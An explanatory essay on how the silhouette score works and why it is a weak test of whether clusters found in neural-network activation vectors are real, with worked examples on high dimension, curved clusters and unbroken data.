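# Can silhouette scores validate clusters found in neural network activations?

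## What the silhouette score measures and what it is asked to prove

The silhouette score is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well a division of data into groups fits the distances between the data points. Rousseeuw's *Silhouettes* (1987) introduced it as an aid to reading the output of clustering algorithms, and most fields that sort data into groups have since adopted it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, now use it to choose how many groups to report and to argue that the groups they found are real.

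Researchers usually cluster activation vectors. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers that feeds the next one. A language model computes one such list, called an activation vector, per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), often with thousands of entries. If each entry serves as a coordinate, the vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and taking one vector from each of ten thousand prompts gives a cloud of ten thousand points.

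A clustering algorithm sorts such points into groups whose members lie near each other. If every point belongs to exactly one group, the result is a partition. The best-known algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It aims to minimise the sum of the squared distances between points and their centres. It does not check whether the data contain groups. Rousseeuw wrote that clustering methods "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like", and he wanted a way to tell a partition that reflects structure from one that only divides the data.

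### The definition, and an example by hand

The calculation needs only the partition and the distances between points. For any one point:

- a is its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster;
- b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, meaning the cluster for which this mean is smallest;
- its silhouette width is (b − a) / max(a, b).

When a is smaller than b, the width equals 1 − a/b, so a width of 0.5 means that the point's own cluster is on average half as far away as the nearest alternative. A width near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A width near 0 means that the point is about equally far from two clusters and could belong to either. A negative width means that the point is on average closer to another cluster than to its own, and a point with a width near −1 is almost certainly in the wrong cluster.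 The average silhouette width (ASW) is the mean over all points, which most papers report as "the silhouette score".

Six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 split naturally into two clusters, the first three and the last three. For the point 0, a is the mean distance to 1 and 2, which is 1.5, and b is the mean distance to 10, 11 and 12, which is 11. Its width is therefore 9.5/11, or 0.86. The table gives all six widths for this partition and for one in which the point 2 forms its own cluster.

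| Point | a and b, two groups | Width | a and b, three groups | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and 11 | 0.86 | 1 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 and 10 | 0.90 | 1 and 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 9 | 0.83 | no other members | 0 (convention) |
| 10 | 1.5 and 9 | 0.83 | 1.5 and 8 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 1 and 10 | 0.90 | 1 and 9 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 1.5 and 11 | 0.86 | 1.5 and 10 | 0.85 |
| ASW | | 0.87 | | 0.51 |

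The silhouette scores of 0 and 1 fall the most, because another cluster is now close to them and b is much smaller. The far group's scores hardly change.

The zero for the lone point is a convention. With no other members in the cluster, a has no value, and Rousseeuw set the width to 0, calling the choice arbitrary but the most neutral one. A cheaper variant, the simplified silhouette, replaces the mean distances with distances to cluster centres. A lone point is its own centre, so a is 0 and the width is 1. In the simplified version the example scores 0.93 with two groups, 0.84 with three, and a perfect 1 with six clusters of one point each. (The ordinary ASW of those six singletons is 0.)

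Papers mix up the two versions. Schütt and Mohammadi (2025), in *Understanding the Theoretical Guarantees of DPM*, state that the best-scoring clustering would make every point its own cluster, and present the zero convention as the remedy. Their claim holds if the score uses distances to centres, as their prose describes, but their formula averages distances between points. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) also describes the score in terms of centres. Rousseeuw himself mentioned the centre-based shortcut, but cautioned that it ties the result to the clustering algorithm, whereas the original can compare partitions from any source.

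The silhouette score depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged, but adding the same amount to every distance moves it towards zero. If all the distances are equal, every partition scores exactly 0. This matters for activation vectors because distances in high-dimensional spaces can become nearly equal.

### What Rousseeuw proposed

The silhouette score is named after a plot in which Rousseeuw drew a bar for each point, as long as the point's silhouette width. He sorted the bars within each cluster from longest to shortest and stacked the clusters down the page. A tight, well-separated cluster appears as a broad block. A block that tapers to nothing contains many points that lie between clusters.

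His main example came from a class of political science students, who rated how different twelve countries were from each other. A partition into two clusters put Western and developing countries in one and communist states plus India in the other, with an ASW of 0.28. India's width was −0.04, so the plot showed that it fitted neither group. With three clusters, the ASW rose to 0.33, and Egypt was now on a boundary. Most of the information here is in the individual bars, which are lost when a paper prints only the average.

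Rousseeuw was cautious about the average silhouette width. He wrote that it "might be used" to select the number of clusters and gave a heuristic argument for doing so. If *k* is too low, the algorithm has to merge natural clusters, which makes *a* large, and if *k* is too high, it has to split one, which makes *b* small because the other half is close by. Either mistake should lower the silhouette widths. In *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*, Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman gave an example in which two natural clusters scored 0.79 and cutting one of them in half lowered the average to 0.65. But *Continuous-time multivariate analysis* (2023) points out that Rousseeuw never treated the highest-scoring *k* as the one true value. He showed both partitions of the twelve countries and allowed that each could be informative.

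Rousseeuw also noted that the method suits compact, clearly separated and roughly spherical clusters rather than curved ones, and that a single outlier can produce a high average. Suppose seven points coincide in one cluster and an eighth, far away, forms its own. Each of the seven has a width of 1, the outlier gets 0 by convention, and the ASW is 0.88. With a thousand points, all but one coinciding, it would be 0.999. He advised checking the plot to see what had produced the number.

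### Two ways of averaging

The ordinary ASW gives every point the same weight, so large clusters dominate it. The macro-averaged silhouette is the mean of each cluster's average score, so a cluster of ten points counts as much as a cluster of ten thousand. In the outlier example, the macro-averaged score would be 0.5 instead of 0.88.

Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, showed how much cluster size can affect the ordinary average, which weights every point equally. They generated four clusters of 100 points each, two of them overlapping. The ordinary average and the macro-average, which weights every cluster equally, were both 0.623. Then they added 5,000 points to a cluster that was well separated from the rest. The other two clusters still overlapped, but the ordinary average rose by 41 percent while the macro-average barely changed. When they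 enlarged a cluster close to others, the ordinary average fell. Anyone whose prompts are mostly of one kind has this problem, since the number of prompts of each kind is often just a decision about what to collect.

Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering*, warn that with macro-averaging, a few small outlying clusters can score well and hide poor structure everywhere else. Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) support this warning with a large experiment in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, in which they searched 62 benchmark data sets for the partitions that maximise each of 52 measures. Maximising a macro-averaged silhouette that excludes single-point clusters from the average tended to produce one huge cluster and some tiny ones, and the results matched expert labels less well than those of the ordinary silhouette. *Composite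 Silhouette* (2026) proposes a weighted combination of the two averages, computed over many subsamples. Sträng and Dinh instead recommend deciding case by case whether small clusters deserve equal weight, and they advise against routinely reporting whichever average is higher.

The names don't distinguish the two averages. *Clustering Algorithms*, a review for genomics researchers, defines the "global silhouette" as the macro-average. *Using sequence analysis to test if human life histories are coherent strategies* describes the macro calculation but calls it the average silhouette width. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that the Python library scikit-learn implements only the ordinary average, while the R package clusterCrit computes the macro-average. Two papers can therefore report different "silhouette scores" for the same partition of the same data.

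### The interpretation bands

Many papers translate the ASW into words with a scale from Kaufman and Rousseeuw's 1990 textbook *Finding Groups in Data*. *Personalized Web-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation Treatments for Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury*, a clustering study of patients, reproduces it:

- above 0.70, a strong structure;
- 0.51 to 0.70, a reasonable structure;
- 0.26 to 0.50, a weak structure that could be artificial;
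- 0.25 or below, no substantial structure.

The life-history study puts the top cut-off at 0.75 and rightly calls the thresholds rules of thumb. They are not derived from sampling theory or from the ASW that data without clusters would produce by chance, and they stay the same regardless of the number of points or dimensions. By this scale, Rousseeuw's own twelve-country example, with an ASW of 0.33, has a weak structure that could be artificial.

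Testing the bands requires data whose groups are known. The silhouette is an internal measure, meaning that it uses only the data and the partition. An external measure compares the partition with labels or outcomes from another source. A common one is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on how many pairs of points are grouped together in both the partition and the labels, or separated in both. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means identical groupings and random assignment gives about 0.

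Sträng and Dinh computed both kinds. For each data set they fixed k at the known number of groups and ran PAMSIL, an algorithm that searches directly for a partition with a high ASW. Some of their results:

| Data | Dimensions | Groups | ASW | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial round clusters | 64 | 5 | 0.249 | 1.00 |
| Ceramic samples | 17 | 2 | 0.358 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 10 | 0.180 | 0.80 |
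| Heart patients | 13 | 2 | 0.161 | 0.45 |
| Wholesale customers | 7 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.39 |

The first row counts against the bands. The algorithm assigned every point correctly to one of five real clusters, yet the ASW was still among the values that supposedly indicate no substantial structure. The wholesale customers have the highest ASW in the table and the lowest agreement with their labels. That row is weaker evidence, because the customers might form good clusters unrelated to the labels that came with the data, an objection that doesn't apply to the artificial clusters in the first row. The rows also use different distance measures.

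The data often rule out a silhouette score close to the nominal maximum of 1. Sträng and Dinh derived a lower ceiling from the distances between points. For a given cluster size m, a point scores highest when its m − 1 nearest neighbours make up the rest of its cluster and all the remaining points form the one competing cluster. The mean distance to those neighbours, divided by the mean distance to the remaining points, is the lowest possible a/b for that size. Subtracting the smallest such ratio across all values of m from 1 gives the highest score the point can have under any partition. The mean of these limits over all points caps the ASW. For the five artificial clusters the cap was 0.376, so 0.249 was two thirds of an upper limit that may itself be unattainable.

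### Four things "validated" can mean

A paper that reports an ASW and then calls its clusters validated may be making any of four claims:

- clusters exist at all, so that the points fall into separate groups and do not form one continuous cloud;
- there are k of them;
- this partition is the right one, with the right points in each group;
- the clusters mean something in the model, in that they match a distinction that the network computes or uses.

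The ASW is undefined for k = 1, because b requires a second cluster, so it cannot compare a clustering with the alternative of no cluster structure. An analyst who tries every k from 2 to 20 and keeps the best will always end up with at least two clusters, even if the data have none. Rousseeuw suggested that it might be better to abandon clustering when even the best average is small, but the five artificial clusters show that real groups can also produce a small average.

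People most often use the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, and Batool and Hennig (2019), in *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width*, call it a popular index for that purpose. Rousseeuw's heuristic argument gives some reason to expect this to work, but simulations are needed to find out how often it does. The score can fail even on easy data. Schütt and Mohammadi generated three round clusters of equal size, with one far from the other two. The correct partition scored 0.70, while merging the two closer clusters scored 0.72.

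Whether a partition has the right members is a stricter question, and Gagolewski and colleagues tested it almost directly. They gave their search the correct k and included the experts' partition among its starting points, so whenever the search ended on a different partition, that partition had scored higher than the experts' on the measure being tested. This happened often enough with the silhouette that they advise against using it to pick out good partitions, although they leave open whether it helps in choosing k. Many of their benchmarks contain rings, spirals and other shapes for which Rousseeuw never recommended the method, so the result is weaker evidence about compact clusters.

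Neither a nor b contains information about what the network does, so the ASW can't show what a cluster means. Two groups of activation vectors could lie far apart because one set of prompts was longer or ended in a question mark, and the ASW would be just as high as if the model had separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Evidence of what a cluster means has to come from labels, behaviour or experiments on the model itself.

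How much an ASW proves also depends on where the partition came from. Sometimes the labels exist before anyone looks at the activations, as when a researcher knows which prompts are in French and which are in English and tests whether the two sets lie apart. These labels weren't chosen to fit the distances, so a clearly positive score is evidence of separation. In other cases, k-means forms the groups from the same activation vectors used to compute the score. The algorithm favors groups with small internal distances, which also raise the score.

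Six evenly spaced points, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, show the size of the effect. If the labels come from outside and alternate along the line, the ASW is −0.20. If k-means chooses two groups, it splits the line in the middle, and the ASW is 0.51, which falls in the band for a reasonable structure. Shuffling the labels at random and recomputing the score is a valid test for the French and English prompts, but not for the k-means groups, because k-means groups would beat shuffled labels even on these evenly spaced points.

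## Why high dimension can push the score towards zero

When data have many independent dimensions, the distances between points are nearly equal, and if they were exactly equal, every partition would score 0. Statisticians call this effect distance concentration. It occurs because the squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the terms are independent, large and small ones tend to offset each other, so the total varies little, relative to its size, from one pair of points to the next.

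*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proves that, for a fixed number of data points and a separate query point, the farthest data point can end up almost exactly as far from the query as the nearest as the number of dimensions grows. This happens if the variance of the distance from the query point to a data point, divided by the square of the mean distance, shrinks to zero. In the paper's simulations with a million points spread evenly over a cube, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

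The condition concerns distances, and having many coordinates doesn't guarantee it. Independent coordinates with the same distribution satisfy it. So does a chain in which each coordinate depends partly on the one before, and in the simulations that chain behaved almost exactly like independent coordinates. But if every coordinate is a copy of the first, the points lie on a diagonal line, and their distances don't concentrate no matter how many copies there are. Points on a flat plane inside a 100-dimensional space behaved like points in two dimensions. Beyer and colleagues also made an exception for query points inside a tight cluster, because the members of that cluster stay clearly closer than everything else.

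François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007) showed in *The Concentration of Fractional Distances* that, for independent, identically distributed coordinates, the mean distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, d, while the standard deviation stays roughly constant. The relative spread therefore falls as 1/√d, so with a hundred times as many dimensions it is a tenth as large.

Changing the distance measure doesn't reliably help. Some researchers proposed replacing straight-line (Euclidean) distance with measures that give less weight to the largest coordinate differences. François and colleagues showed that Euclidean distance and these alternatives all concentrate at the same 1/√d rate, differing only by a constant factor. The proposed measures have a better constant when coordinates are evenly distributed, but they did worse on a set of breast cancer measurements.

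Real coordinates are rarely independent, so François and colleagues also tested data with 34 to more than 8,000 coordinates, including infrared spectra of apples and recordings of spoken words. They shuffled each coordinate separately across the data points, which keeps its distribution but removes its relation to the others. The relative spread of the original data was closer to that of a data set with far fewer independent coordinates than to that of the shuffled version.

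### An effective number of dimensions

The participation ratio turns "far fewer" into a number. It uses the principal axes, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, second most and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these axes, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that this measure of dimension equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and d when the variance is the same along all d directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank, which counts the directions with any variance at all. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the measure is 10, and shrinking one of the ten variances gives a value between 9 and 10.

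For Gaussian data, meaning data with a bell-shaped spread in every direction, the participation ratio alone determines the relative spread of the squared distances. The difference between two independent points has variance 2λ along an axis where the data have variance λ. The squared distance therefore has mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ², which is a special case of a formula in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

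relative spread = √(2 / participation ratio).

The formula gives 0.32 for a participation ratio of 20 and 0.02 for a ratio of 4,096. It doesn't include the number of coordinates, so a layer with 4,096 coordinates can have either value.

The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one more has a variance of 4,095, so that it carries half of the total variance. The participation ratio is then 4. Beyer and colleagues considered a less extreme case, with independent coordinates whose variances shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They showed that distances still concentrate as the number of coordinates goes to infinity. However, the participation ratio grows so slowly that 4,096 such coordinates have only 48 effective dimensions.

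The sample size also limits the estimated participation ratio, which can't exceed the rank. A sample of 200 points varies in at most 199 directions around its mean, so an estimate from 200 prompts will be below 200 even if the true value is in the thousands.

### The score of two Gaussian clusters

The silhouette score compares distances within clusters with distances between them, so distance concentration alone doesn't determine it. The simplest case has two Gaussian clusters of equal size and shape. Let D be the distance between their centres and T the variance within each cluster, summed over all coordinates.

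- Two points from the same cluster have a mean squared distance of 2T, since each point contributes T.
- Two points from different clusters have a mean squared distance of 2T + D².
- If the clusters have a high participation ratio, almost all distances are close to the square roots of these means, so a is about √(2T) and b is about √(2T + D²).
- The silhouette width is 1 − a/b, which gives

ASW ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + D²/(2T)).

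The score of the true partition therefore depends on how large the squared distance between the centres is relative to the total within-cluster variance, T. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 within the clusters, T equals the number of coordinates.

If the centres are 10 apart, a linear classifier can separate the clusters with a flat boundary halfway between the centres, five standard deviations from each. It misclassifies about three points in ten million, regardless of the number of dimensions, because coordinates that don't differ between the clusters add to every distance but don't affect the boundary. The table shows how the ASW changes as these coordinates are added, and compares this with a second case in which the centres differ by 1 along every coordinate.

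| Coordinates | ASW, centres 10 apart | Distance between centres that differ by 1 per coordinate | ASW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.006 | 64 | 0.18 |

The score goes to zero when the separation is confined to a few directions and the other dimensions add only noise, even though the clusters remain just as easy to tell apart. If the separation instead grows with the number of dimensions, D² and T grow together, so the score stays the same.

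Dasgupta and Schulman (2013), in *A Two-Round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures*, describe two ways the distance between cluster centres can behave as dimensions are added. If each new measurement helps a little to distinguish the groups, which is the usual argument for collecting many, the distance grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. But Gaussian clusters can also be distinguishable at a fixed distance, however many dimensions there are. In their analysis, for d dimensions and unit variances, individual distances reveal the clusters only if the centres are much more than d^(1/4) apart. For 4,096 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 8. Above that threshold, two points from the same cluster are almost always closer together than two points from different clusters.

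Centres 64 apart are well above it. Distances within a cluster average 90.5, distances between clusters average 110.9, and both vary by only about 1. Even in a sample of ten thousand points, every pair from the same cluster would almost certainly be closer together than every pair from different clusters. The clusters are very well separated, yet the ASW is 0.18, which counts as "no substantial structure" on the textbook scale.

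Centres 10 apart are close to the threshold, and a single distance is a poor guide to whether two points share a cluster. The average distance is 90.5 within clusters and 91.1 between them, and a random pair from different clusters is closer together than a random pair from the same cluster about 35 percent of the time. But a and b are averages, so with a thousand points per cluster most of the noise cancels, and b is slightly larger than a for nearly every point. Rousseeuw's plot would show the clusters as two extremely thin blocks with almost no negative bars. The average of 0.006 doesn't distinguish this from a mixture of positive and negative widths that nearly cancel.

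On the textbook scale, a reasonable structure starts at a score of 0.51. To reach that score, two clusters with unit variance in every coordinate need centres 8 apart in 10 dimensions and 161 apart in 4,096. So if the extra coordinates carry independent noise, a fixed cut-off requires much more separation in a large network layer than in a small one.

The formula also predicts scores that other researchers have measured. Sträng and Dinh generated round clusters with a standard tool that places the centres at random, so the distance between them grows with dimension. The algorithm they used recovered the true clusters in all six data sets. The table compares the ASW they found with the value the formula gives for their average distance between centres.

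| Coordinates | Clusters | Standard deviation per coordinate | Average distance between centres | ASW from the formula | ASW measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 | 2 | 47.0 | 0.68 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 2 | 2 | 64.5 | 0.67 | 0.673 |
| 64 | 5 | 6 | 65.2 | 0.28 | 0.249 |
| 128 | 7 | 3 | 92.3 | 0.54 | 0.522 |
| 300 | 5 | 2 | 143.7 | 0.68 | 0.668 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 4 | 263.1 | 0.43 | 0.417 |

With more than two clusters, the formula gives a slightly high score, probably because b depends on the nearest other cluster, which is closer than the average one. The data set with the lowest score has only 64 dimensions, but its clusters are wide relative to the distance between them. The clusters in 1,024 dimensions score 0.417. *Clustering Evaluation in High-Dimensional Data* (Tomašev and Radovanović, 2016) reports simulations in which the silhouette score of the true clusters even rose with dimension.

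Dasgupta and Schulman also looked at real data, fitting one Gaussian to each of the ten digits in a collection of handwritten numerals with 256 coordinates per image. The closest pair of digits had centres 0.63 radii apart, where the radius is √T. Two equally wide clusters at that distance would have an ASW of about 0.09.

A low participation ratio does not protect the score. In the earlier example, one coordinate carried half of the variance and the participation ratio was only 4, so distances vary a great deal. If two clusters have that spread and their centres are 10 apart along one of the other coordinates, T is 8,190 and the ASW is still below 0.01, because the variance along the large coordinate is enough to hide the separation. High dimension is therefore only one way to get a score near zero. Any large source of variance unrelated to the clusters has the same effect, whether it is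 spread over thousands of directions or concentrated in one. How much of this variance activation vectors have, and how it is spread, has to be measured.

### Hubs

The two-cluster formula treats all the points in a cluster as interchangeable, but in high-dimensional data some points are consistently closer to the others. A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. If we list each point's five nearest neighbours, the average point appears on five lists, but a hub may appear on many more and some points appear on none.

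Hubs arise because a point slightly closer to the centre of the data is, on average, slightly closer to every other point. In two or three dimensions this hardly matters, since most points have their own close neighbours. But when all distances are nearly equal, being slightly closer is enough to make the same point a nearest neighbour of many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) found in *Hubs in Space* that the effect depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the data really occupy, rather than on the number of coordinates.

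They also measured how hubs affect the silhouette. They grouped several high-dimensional data sets into as many clusters as there were known classes, and counted how many neighbour lists each point appeared on. Points whose count was more than two standard deviations above the average were treated as hubs. They compared the hubs with an equal number of points that appeared on the fewest lists, and with randomly chosen points. Both the hubs and the rarely listed points had lower silhouette widths than the random ones. The rarely listed points were far from everything, including their own cluster, so a was large, while the hubs were close to many points in other clusters, so b was small.

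Being central doesn't in itself lower a point's score. In the two-Gaussian example with 100 coordinates and centres 10 apart, a point exactly at the centre of its cluster would have an a of 10 and a b of 14.1. Its width would be 0.29, well above the average of 0.18. A hub lowers the score when it lies towards the other clusters, so that b falls by more than a. Tomašev and Radovanović note that this happens especially when there are many clusters.

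*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found troublesome hubs in word and text embeddings, which resemble the activation vectors of language models. But hubs and distance concentration seem to be weaker when the data has clusters. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, found both to be milder in data with 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters than in a single Gaussian cloud.

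### The highest score the data allow

A low score could mean that the partition is poor or that no partition of these points could do much better. Sträng and Dinh's upper bound on the score helps to distinguish these cases. It depends only on the distances between the points, so an analyst can compute it before clustering.

The calculation sorts each point's distances to the others. If there are n points and a point's cluster has m members, the lowest a/b it could have is

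q(m) = (mean of the m − 1 smallest distances) / (mean of the n − m largest distances).

The denominator is an upper limit on b because the mean distance to the nearest other cluster can't exceed the mean distance to all points outside the point's own cluster. As before, the point's silhouette score is at most 1 minus the smallest q(m), and the mean of these limits is the ceiling on the ASW.

For the six points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the sorted distances from the point 0 are 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. In a cluster of two, q is 1/8.75, or 0.11. In a cluster of three it is 1.5/11, or 0.14, and it is higher still in larger clusters. The limit for this point is therefore 0.89, slightly above its width of 0.86 in the natural partition. For the point 1, q is lowest in a cluster of three, where the limit of 0.90 equals the point's actual width. The limit averages 0.88 over all six points, and the natural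 partition scores 0.87.

Each point can reach its own limit under some partition, but that partition may differ from point to point. Here the point 0 would score highest when paired with 1, while 1 would score highest in a group of three. There may therefore be no single partition under which the average score reaches its ceiling.

Sorting all the distances takes on the order of n² log n steps, only slightly more than computing the ASW. Memory is the tighter constraint, since the ten billion pairwise distances between a hundred thousand points take up 40 gigabytes. Sträng and Dinh therefore put the practical limit at a few tens of thousands of points and suggest using a random subset for larger datasets.

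They also compute a stricter ceiling that rules out clusters below a chosen size. Many points have one very close neighbour, so the ordinary ceiling often depends on tiny clusters that nobody would report. The table shows both ceilings for five real data sets, with the minimum size for each set to that of the smallest cluster in the partition they found.

| Data | Coordinates | ASW found | Ceiling | Ceiling with minimum size |
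|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in tumours | 20,531 | 0.225 | 0.419 | 0.323 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.180 | 0.620 | 0.463 |
| Ceramic samples | 17 | 0.358 | 0.621 | 0.403 |
| Heart patients | 13 | 0.161 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| Wholesale customers | 7 | 0.400 | 0.951 | 0.574 |

The bound is most useful for the ceramic samples. Their ASW of 0.358 counts as weak on the textbook scale, but no partition into clusters of at least 44 samples could exceed 0.403. The score was about 11 percent below that bound, and the clusters matched the known classes perfectly. For the tumours, 0.225 is at least 70 percent of the best possible score for clusters of 77 or more. For the digits, the gap between the score of 0.180 and the bound of 0.463 could mean that a much better partition exists or that the bound is loose.

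Sträng and Dinh expect the upper bound on the score to be most informative in high dimensions, where distances become similar and lower the bound. They point out that the tumour data have both the most coordinates and the lowest bound. This is only one data set, but the reasoning agrees with the mathematics of concentration. If the 20,531 coordinates were independent and had equal variance, a point's nearest neighbour among 808 samples would be only about 1 percent closer than average, and the bound would be near 0.01. The actual bound is 0.419, so these data have far fewer effective dimensions than their number of coordinates suggests.

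The upper bound becomes loose when there are many clusters, because it replaces the distance to the nearest other cluster with the mean distance to all the remaining points. Sträng and Dinh tested it on 40,000 photographs of 1,000 objects, described by their colours, and obtained a bound of 0.914. A partition into 1,000 clusters scored 0.133 and agreed moderately with the true objects (adjusted Rand index 0.27). A partition into two clusters scored 0.502 but agreed with the objects no better than chance (adjusted Rand index 0). Choosing the partition with the score closest to the bound would therefore have meant choosing the one with two clusters.

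A high ceiling isn't evidence of clusters either. It only requires each point to have some neighbours much closer than the rest, which can easily happen in an unbroken cloud. Six evenly spaced points on a line have a ceiling of 0.65, and a thousand have one above 0.99, although no gap divides either set into clusters.

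## Curved clusters and data with no clusters

Even in two dimensions, where distances don't concentrate, the ASW can be low for groups with a wide gap between them and high for data with no gap. Both errors can be calculated exactly for a few simple shapes.

### A ring around a core

Suppose one cluster is a tight core and the other is a thin ring of radius R around it, with nothing in between. Two ring points separated by an angle θ, seen from the centre, are 2R sin(θ/2) apart. Averaged over all angles this is 4R/π, or 1.27R, which is a for every ring point. The core is at distance R, so b = R. The silhouette width of a ring point is therefore

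b/a − 1 = π/4 − 1 = −0.21.

A negative silhouette width normally suggests that a point is in the wrong cluster, but every point in the ring has a negative width. The radius R cancels out, so a larger ring with a wider gap gets exactly the same score.

The core points score almost 1 because their a is close to 0. The ASW depends on how many points each cluster has. It is 0.39 when the core and the ring have equal numbers of points, and −0.10 when the ring has ten times as many as the core.

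The ring's score gets slightly worse in higher dimensions. On the surface of a three-dimensional sphere of radius R, the mean distance between points is 4R/3 and the score is −0.25. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions from the centre are nearly perpendicular, so almost every pair of points on the sphere is about √2·R apart and the score tends to 1/√2 − 1 ≈ −0.29.

If the ring is cut into six equal arcs and the core is left alone, each ring point is close to the rest of its cluster and further, on average, from the next arc. The ring points then average 0.51, and with equal numbers of points in the ring and core, the ASW rises from 0.39 to 0.75. On the textbook scale, the correct partition counts as a weak structure, while the one that splits a real cluster into six counts as a strong one. Using more arcs raises the ASW slightly further, towards 0.76, so it does not show that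 the ring has been cut too finely until the arcs contain only a few points each.

The error comes from averaging distances over the whole cluster. Each ring point has close neighbours, and these form an unbroken chain around the ring. But *a* also includes the distances to points on the far side of the ring, which are larger than the distance to the core.

### Convexity and compactness

The usual explanation is that the silhouette assumes convex clusters. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is not true of a ring. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives nested rings and two interlocking half-moons as standard examples. Splitting each half-moon into shorter arcs improves the score, so an analyst who maximises it will report too many clusters.

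The silhouette score needs clusters that are small compared with the distance to the next cluster, and convex clusters don't always meet this condition. Two parallel line segments, each ten times as long as the gap between them, are both convex and visibly separate. Their ASW is only about 0.075, because most of a segment is much further from any given point on it than the nearest part of the other segment is. Cutting both segments in the middle and grouping the two left halves together and the two right halves together gives a score of 0.59. Beer, Krieger and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *DISCO* and found that the silhouette score fell as the parallel lines grew longer.

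They also measured the effect on curved shapes. For three interlocking spirals, the true groups had an ASW of 0.00, while k-means partitions that cut across the spirals averaged 0.36. For a collection of nine irregular shapes, the figures were −0.01 and 0.40.

k-means has a stricter problem with convexity. Because it goes by the nearest centre, the boundary between any two clusters is flat, and no flat boundary can separate a ring from its core. *Central Description Length (CDL) Clustering Validation Index* (2026) notes that k-means can handle such data only after a transformation that has to be chosen and tuned. So if a researcher runs k-means for every k from 2 to 20 and keeps the partition with the highest ASW, the correct partition is never among the candidates. This could matter for activation vectors, since language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, along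 circles.

### Clusters with unequal spreads

Round clusters can produce the same error if one is much wider than the other. Let the total variances of the two clusters be T₁ and T₂, with T₁ the larger, and let D again be the distance between their centres. In high dimension, a point in the wide cluster has

- a ≈ √(2T₁),
- b ≈ √(T₁ + T₂ + D²).

Its width is negative whenever T₁ − T₂ is larger than D². The ring and core are the extreme case, where D = 0 and T₂ = 0, and the formula again gives 1/√2 − 1.

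Even a small difference in spread can give the wider of two well-separated clusters negative scores. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1 in one cluster and 1.2 in the other, and the centres are 10 apart. A flat boundary about 4.5 standard deviations from each centre misclassifies only about three points in a million. But T₁ − T₂ is 440 and D² is 100, so points in the wide cluster score about −0.06, while points in the narrow one score about 0.11. The centres would have to be more than 21 apart for the wide cluster's typical score to be positive.

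With equal numbers of points, the ASW is 0.026, almost the same as the 0.024 for two clusters that each have a standard deviation of 1. The difference isn't visible in the average, but Rousseeuw's plot would show one block of positive bars and one of negative bars. When nearly all of a cluster's scores are negative, it's worth checking whether the cluster is wider than its neighbour before concluding that its points are in the wrong cluster.

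### A reasonable score from an unbroken line

The opposite error is easiest to see on a straight line with points spread evenly along it. There are no clusters. Cut the line in the middle, and measure lengths so that each half has length 1. For a point at distance t from the cut,

- a = (t² + (1 − t)²)/2,
- b = t + 1/2.

The silhouette width is then 1 − (2t² − 2t + 1)/(2t + 1). It is 0 at the cut and rises to 0.67 at the end of the line, with a maximum a little before that. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives

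ASW = 2 − (5/4) ln 3 = 0.63.

This counts as a reasonable structure. The six evenly spaced points from earlier scored 0.51 because, with so few points, the average distance from a point to the others in its group is larger.

If the line is cut into more pieces, those in the interior have a neighbour on both sides, so no point is more than half a piece away from a cut. Averaging the same expression over t from 0 to 1/2 gives

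9/4 − (5/2) ln 2 = 0.52.

The two end pieces still average 0.63 because each has a neighbour on only one side. The ASW for k equal pieces is the weighted mean of these two values.

| Pieces (k) | ASW |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.52 |

The score never drops below 0.517, so every k in the table passes as reasonable. A smooth closed curve has no end pieces, and once the pieces are short enough to be nearly straight, its score is about 0.52 regardless of how many there are. On real data, small variations in point density would determine which k scored highest.

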